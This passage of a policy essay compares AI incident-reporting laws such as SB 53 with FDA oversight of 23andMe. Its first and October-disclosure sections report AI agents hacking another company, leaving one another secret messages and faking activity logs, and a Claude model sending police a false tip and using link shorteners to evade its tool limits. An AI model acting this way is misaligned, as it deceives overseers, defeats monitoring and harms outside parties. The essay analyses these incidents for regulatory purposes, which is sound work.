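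An official of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the statute's exclusion applies only to the deception category and only to evaluations designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking.

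In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 of the agents (copies of the models working on their own) had joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring, so whether it was reportable would depend on whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The official had spoken before those findings came out. A spokesperson for his agency later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but in this incident software that its developer had failed to contain attacked another company.

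The public learned of the attack because the two companies chose to disclose it, and OpenAI set the terms of the outside inquiry. The investigators could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. California's attorney general, who does not have to accept such terms, has since opened an investigation.

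In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Under this proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

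### Anthropic's October disclosure under each law

Milder incidents are a better test of the reporting rules because they are more common and can give early warning. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites, some run by government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

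In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Fortune and the Business Times reported that the tip was submitted in July on a Philadelphia police site. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

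No state law required Anthropic to report these incidents. Only California's was in force, and nothing in the disclosure suggests injury, catastrophic damage or a materially increased risk of it. The New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report even if they had been in force, because they cover much the same incidents with a shorter deadline. In the EU, the closest requirement is the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but Anthropic could fairly argue that incidents with minimal impact were not serious.

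The next table shows how two possible changes would apply to the four kinds of behaviour. One is OpenAI's proposal. The other adapts the FDA's malfunction rule and would require developers to report any unintended action that could cause serious harm if it happened again.

| What Claude did | Reportable under SB 53 | Under OpenAI's proposal | Under a near-miss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw | No | Probably | Yes |
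| Submitted a sensitive form, such as the false tip | No | No | Yes |
| Reached data that required a token or a fee | No | Perhaps, if the data was confidential | Depends on the data |
| Used link-shortening services to get round limits in its own web tool | Almost certainly not | No | Probably, since the limits were a safeguard |

OpenAI's definition would have covered its own attack on Hugging Face but not the false tip, because the tip didn't bypass a security control. A more convincing tip could still have led police to question an innocent man. A rule requiring reports of near misses would cover the tip, but it would also produce many more reports. The regulator could limit that burden by asking for prompt reports only where a repeat could endanger people or essential services, and for a monthly list of the rest.

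Reporting deadlines that run from discovery also achieve little if nobody looks for incidents. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. In August the company noticed that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have started seven months after that event. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. A law could require regular searches like these, at least wherever a developer tests models that might reach the internet, and the auditors in Illinois could check that they took place.

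The case for the present laws is that they are a beginning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and the government verifying what they say. The paper also urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Since drafting the paper, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives the reports.

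If SB 53 is meant to gather evidence, its threshold is too high, because the law should have produced a report when AI models broke into another company. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly totals, starting in 2027. The FDA's database has gaps, but it lets a hospital or a rival manufacturer read about a particular device. California could publish a short description of each incident once the developer has fixed the fault, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

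### What the FDA's review of 23andMe left out

In 2023 an attacker used passwords stolen from other websites to get into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, which did not require a second proof of identity. Many of those customers had joined a feature that shows people their genetic relatives, and the attacker used it to copy profile information about some 6.9 million people, roughly 490 for each account. Lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry then appeared for sale online.

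Britain's Information Commissioner found that the attack on 23andMe had lasted from April to September 2023, and fined the company £2.31 million. In August, during the attack, the FDA cleared the company's report on 41 more BRCA variants. The FDA's review concerned whether the test worked and what customers would understand, so the agency had no reason to refuse, even though the company was losing control of data about its customers and their families.

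23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, with data on about 15 million customers among its main assets. The drug company Regeneron offered $256 million for most of the business. A non-profit founded by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of 23andMe, then outbid Regeneron with $305 million, or about $20 a customer. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent. By June, about 1.9 million people had asked 23andMe to delete their data. A judge approved the sale that month. The federal medical privacy law gave these customers little protection because it covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but generally not companies that sell tests directly to the public.

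It made sense for the FDA to limit its review to questions it could answer well, and a review that tried to cover everything might never finish. But customers may take approval as a sign that the whole product is safe, and no other agency had to check 23andMe's login security before the company collected millions of people's DNA. The FTC could act on broken privacy promises, but usually only after people had been harmed.

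The federal review of frontier models is even narrower, because its benchmark measures only hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form and GPT-4o flattered people into bad decisions, and neither required hacking skill. A hacking test also does not show how safely OpenAI stores the medical records that people upload to ChatGPT Health, or who would get them if the company were sold. The FDA requires 23andMe to tell customers which variants its test misses. Officials who review an AI model could likewise publish a list of the risks they did not examine and name the agency, if any, responsible for each.

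## Freedom to buy and harm to others

The FDA's rules protected 23andMe's customers, but they also stopped adults from buying information about their own bodies. Critics who want the government to leave consumer genetics alone rely on four premises:

1. A genetic test gives the buyer information about herself.
2. If that information does harm, the harm falls mainly on her.
3. The harm is usually small.
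4. Adults should be free to take small risks with their own lives.

If all four premises are true, a company should be able to sell the test without asking permission. This reasoning goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argued that a government may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for his own good. Mill would not have needed the premise that the harm is small, because he thought adults may take large risks too, as mountaineers do. That premise matters to people who think a government may sometimes stop adults from seriously hurting themselves.

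The argument also assumes that the buyer knows roughly what she is buying. Much of the dispute over the FDA's 2013 letter was about that assumption.

### The exchange over the 2013 letter

Robert Green, a geneticist, and Nita Farahany, a law professor, argued for lighter control in the journal *Nature* in January 2014. They objected that the FDA had acted on speculation about harm, although studies of more than 5,000 people had found little distress or inappropriate treatment. In two surveys, at most about 1% of customers had changed a prescription medicine without consulting a doctor. Green and Farahany compared a report on common variants to a bathroom scale, which can suggest a health problem but does not diagnose one. They wanted 23andMe to say more about the accuracy of its tests, and thought sales should continue unless evidence of harm appeared.

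A few weeks later, Annas and Elias defended the agency in *23andMe and the FDA* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014). They expected that people would eventually control their own genomic information, as patients had won access to their medical records. But they thought it was too early to frame the dispute as freedom against paternalism, because nobody had yet validated the tests' predictions. In their view, the FDA was only asking 23andMe to show that its tests did what it claimed. Customers were losing little in the meantime, since family history was probably at least as informative.

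The comparison with a bathroom scale is weak because a person can check a scale against another one but cannot check a BRCA result at home. The GAO also found in 2010 that companies gave the same customers contradictory predictions, so some companies were selling poor ones. The argument for freedom to buy does not defend selling an unreliable prediction to a woman who thinks she is paying for a reliable one.

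Green and Farahany had the better case on emotional harm, for which the FDA had offered no evidence. But their 1% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because more than 500,000 people had bought consumer tests by then, and 1% of them would be more than 5,000 people changing a medicine on their own. Many of those changes may have been harmless, but the FDA was worried about the few customers who might stop taking a drug such as warfarin.

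The FDA's later rules took something from both sides, since 23andMe had to prove accuracy and comprehension but not any benefit to health.

### What happens to people who learn their risks

Cinnamon Bloss and colleagues published the largest early study in 2011. They offered discounted Navigenics tests to employees of health and technology companies, among others, and 3,639 people enrolled. Of these, 2,037 completed a survey some months after receiving their results. On average, their anxiety, fat intake and exercise had not changed significantly, and about 90% showed no distress over the test. However, the study had no control group, and the 44% who did not complete the survey may have included some of the people most upset by their results.

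Results about Alzheimer's disease seem more likely to cause distress than most. Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer’s Disease*, reported the first trial in a series called REVEAL. The team recruited 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with the disease, and randomly chose 111 to learn which versions of the APOE gene they had. The other 51 received only a risk estimate based on family history, age and sex. Over the following year the groups barely differed:

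| Average score over the year | Told their result | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 63) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Depression (0 to 60) | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Distress about the test (0 to 75) | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Among people who were told their results, those with the risky version of the gene scored 8.5 for distress about the test, compared with 4.8 for those without it. Withholding results also had a drawback, because eight of the 51 people who were not told dropped out, some because they wanted their results.

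These participants had far more help than a 23andMe customer gets. They attended a 90-minute group session, met a genetic counsellor individually and could get a referral if their scores rose sharply. Of the 301 people who had a first telephone interview, 118 withdrew before giving blood, so those who feared the result most may have excluded themselves. The trial also excluded people who were already very anxious or depressed, though this ruled out only two.

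Two later REVEAL trials tried shorter counselling and results by telephone, but kept similar exclusions. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* reports that they also excluded anyone with two or more affected close relatives. A review, *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, found little psychological harm across the research. It also found, unexpectedly, that learning their APOE results could make people rate their own memory as worse, and that some of them then did worse on memory tests.

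Sellers often claim that genetic results motivate people to live more healthily. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, combined 18 trials and found no significant effect on smoking, diet or exercise, and no increase in depression or anxiety. The six smoking trials, with 2,663 people, gave an odds ratio for quitting of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35). That range is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction, and the researchers rated most of the evidence as low quality.

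Surveys of customers are much more favourable. Green and Farahany cited one in which 42% of 1,051 people reported healthier habits after testing. But people who buy a health test may already be planning to change, and a survey without a control group cannot show whether the result persuaded them. The trials are better evidence, and they suggest that testing changes the average customer's life very little.

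### What an average can hide

A few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. Suppose that learning about APOE raised one person's anxiety score by 20 points and did nothing to 199 others. The average would rise by 0.1 points, which is the difference between the two REVEAL groups. Green and colleagues looked for individuals with large changes and found them spread evenly across the groups, but only 111 people learned their results, so the study could easily have missed a rare reaction. Even if none of the 111 had reacted seriously, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about 2.7%.

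Bloss's larger study could also have missed serious harm, though only at a lower rate. Even if none of the 2,037 people had suffered serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as one in 680. Among the nine million customers 23andMe had by 2020, that would be about 13,000 people. This is an upper limit, and nobody has shown that so many were harmed, but surveys of average anxiety cannot rule it out. To find out, researchers would need to follow people with the most alarming results, especially false ones.

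*Behavioural changes, sharing behaviour and psychological responses*, a 2017 review of studies of consumer tests, includes a survey in which 15% of customers said their health anxiety had fallen and 1.6% said it had risen. Blocking the test to protect the smaller group would deny the larger group that reassurance. Some of the reassurance may be false, though, if the test leaves out most harmful variants.

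### Relatives did not buy the test

A genetic test result gives information about the buyer's relatives as well as the buyer. If a woman carries a harmful BRCA variant, each of her sisters and children has about a 50% chance of carrying it, and she almost certainly inherited it from one of her parents. If she has an identical twin, the twin carries it too and may not want to know.

Relatives can benefit from a customer's test. 23andMe invited 136 customers with harmful BRCA variants to an interview, and 32 accepted. Thirty of their relatives then took a test, and 13 learned that they had the variant. The company had an interest in the result, and more than three-quarters of the invited customers did not take part, so the study cannot show how families usually respond.

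Relatives can also lose privacy when someone takes a test. In 2018 Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that a database of about 1.3 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for 60% of Americans of European descent. Investigators can often use such a match to identify a person, even one who never took a test. The 2023 attack on 23andMe also exposed people's data through their relatives' accounts.

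These effects justify rules on how companies store and share DNA data, because a customer cannot consent to the risks on her relatives' behalf. They do not justify giving relatives a veto over the purchase, since a woman is free to tell a newspaper that her mother had breast cancer, which also reveals something about her sisters.

### Genetic results as speech

Research ethics guidelines often discourage or prohibit scientists from telling participants about uncertain genetic findings. Barbara Evans, a law professor, asked whether legal restrictions of this kind could violate the scientist's right to free speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution if the participant has asked for the result and the scientist wants to give it. Under American law, the fear that lay people will misunderstand true information is usually a weak reason to suppress it.

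Green and Farahany cited two court decisions that supported the wider argument against the FDA. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the spreading of information as speech and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a lawful drug for unapproved uses.

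Evans's argument is strongest for a scientist who already holds a result and describes its uncertainty honestly, and weaker for a company that advertises a test. Courts give commercial speech less protection, and they give misleading commercial speech none. They also let the government require factual warnings more readily than ban a statement. The FDA's 2017 rules would therefore probably survive a challenge better than a permanent ban on health reports would. 23andMe complied with the 2013 letter, so no court decided the question in its case.

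### Harm to chatbot users

Most of the argument for freedom to buy also applies to an adult who asks a chatbot about her own health. She decides whether to follow the answer, and she suffers most if it is wrong. She may also have no affordable alternative. But a father who asks about his baby's fever is taking a risk on someone else's behalf, and his consent doesn't protect the baby.

The evidence on emotional harm from chatbots has much the same weaknesses as the early genetic surveys. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers had randomly assigned only the style of chatbot and the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. In a Dartmouth trial the same year, 210 adults with symptoms of depression,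 anxiety or an eating disorder got either a chatbot built for therapy or a place on a waiting list. The chatbot group improved considerably more, but researchers supervised their conversations, and ordinary users cannot expect such supervision.

Rare harm matters even more for chatbots than for genetic tests, because so many people use them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot's behaviour in a crisis therefore affects a very large number of people, none of whom would be visible in an average satisfaction score. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these users' distress, and some of them may have mentioned it nowhere else.

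Several families have sued chatbot companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, some of them concerning adults.

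Allegations in a lawsuit are unproven, and a few cases cannot show how often chatbots do harm. But the cases do expose a limit of the freedom argument, which Mill himself did not apply to children. The argument also works poorly for adults in a severe mental crisis, because their illness has damaged their ability to weigh risks. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, reflects these limits. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and imposes extra duties toward users they know are minors, while still letting other adults use the product.

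### Harm to strangers

The freedom argument fails when someone uses a model to attack a stranger. A buyer can accept risks for himself, but he cannot accept them for a hospital he attacks. Better labels and comprehension studies would not help, because the attacker already understands the product and is getting what he wants from it.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attacker connects a program written for testing a network's defences to a cheap open model, or to a commercial model through an illegal reseller. The program then searches for weaknesses, learning from its failures and trying again at little cost. The most prominent of these programs,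 Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

The NCSC's post shows who was harmed more clearly than it shows what regulation would have helped. The agency did not say how many attacks there were. It found nothing new about the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Many attackers used open models, so a review of closed frontier models would not have stopped them. The threat may be changing, however. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published a week later, warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation.

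**Defenders use the same models.** The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that the volunteers and companies who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker loses little if his program makes a mistake, while a hospital that lets an AI agent change its network could shut down its own wards.

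Delaying a model can also hurt strangers. If a bank has to wait for the model, its customers stay exposed for longer to any security flaw the model would have found. Delay protects strangers on balance only if it holds back attackers more than defenders, which is the purpose of giving defenders a head start.

The most common objection to restricting AI models is that governments usually punish people who misuse a general-purpose tool rather than restrict the tool. Nobody needs a licence to buy a kitchen knife, even though some people use one to kill. Anthropic takes a similar approach as a private company, and banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number includes only the accounts it caught, and Anthropic cannot ban someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

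Punishment deters crime only if offenders expect to be caught. To deter a thief who hopes to steal $50,000 and has a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing $5 million. Police can find most people who commit a stabbing, but they rarely arrest a hacker working from a country that won't extradite him. Governments already restrict some useful tools in advance when one misuse can hurt many people. Quarry owners, for example, need a licence to use explosives. Most AI models are more like knives, which people can buy without a licence, but a model that can break into well-defended networks with little human help is more like explosives. The case for reviewing such a model before release does not depend on whether governments should protect buyers from themselves.

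### Whether a model's output is protected speech

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment covers a model's output. Character.AI raised this defence in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against it. In May 2025, federal district judge Anne Conway in central Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but let most of the claims go forward, including those that treated the app as a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

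Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that AI output deserves free-speech protection largely because people have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that nobody is communicating when a model generates text, since neither the developer nor the user chose the words. The argument based on readers' interests is more persuasive for political or medical questions. A government that could freely forbid chatbots to criticise or defend a vaccine policy would control much of what people read.

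That argument gives much less protection to working attack software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The order was lawful because it targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The same distinction could support a rule against releasing a model that can write and run attacks, but not a rule against discussing computer security with a chatbot.

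### Which genetic lessons fit which risk

The best precedent for an AI risk depends on who suffers the harm and whether that person agreed to run the risk.

| Risk | Who suffers most | Could that person accept the risk? | What fits from genetic testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice to an adult about herself | The user | Yes, if she knows how reliable the advice is | Accuracy evidence, specific warnings, comprehension studies |
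| Harmful conversation with a child or a person in crisis | The user | Not reliably | Keeping the riskiest uses back until there is evidence |
| Wrong advice about somebody else | A child, patient or relative | No | Accuracy evidence; a warning helps only if the user heeds it |
| Help with an attack | Strangers | No | Evidence before release, but not warnings or comprehension studies |

Mill drew a similar line when he considered the sale of poisons, which people bought for both innocent and murderous purposes. To protect the buyer, he would accept a label stating the danger, but not a rule requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make lawful purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. To protect other people, he would let the government require the seller to record the buyer's name, the amount and the stated purpose.

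The FDA's warnings on 23andMe's reports serve the same purpose as Mill's label for poisons. The identity checks that OpenAI requires before it relaxes its safeguards on hacking resemble his register of buyers. Those checks can help investigators trace attackers who use their own accounts, but they fail when attackers buy access from one of the illegal resellers the NCSC described, because the accounts are not in the attackers' names.
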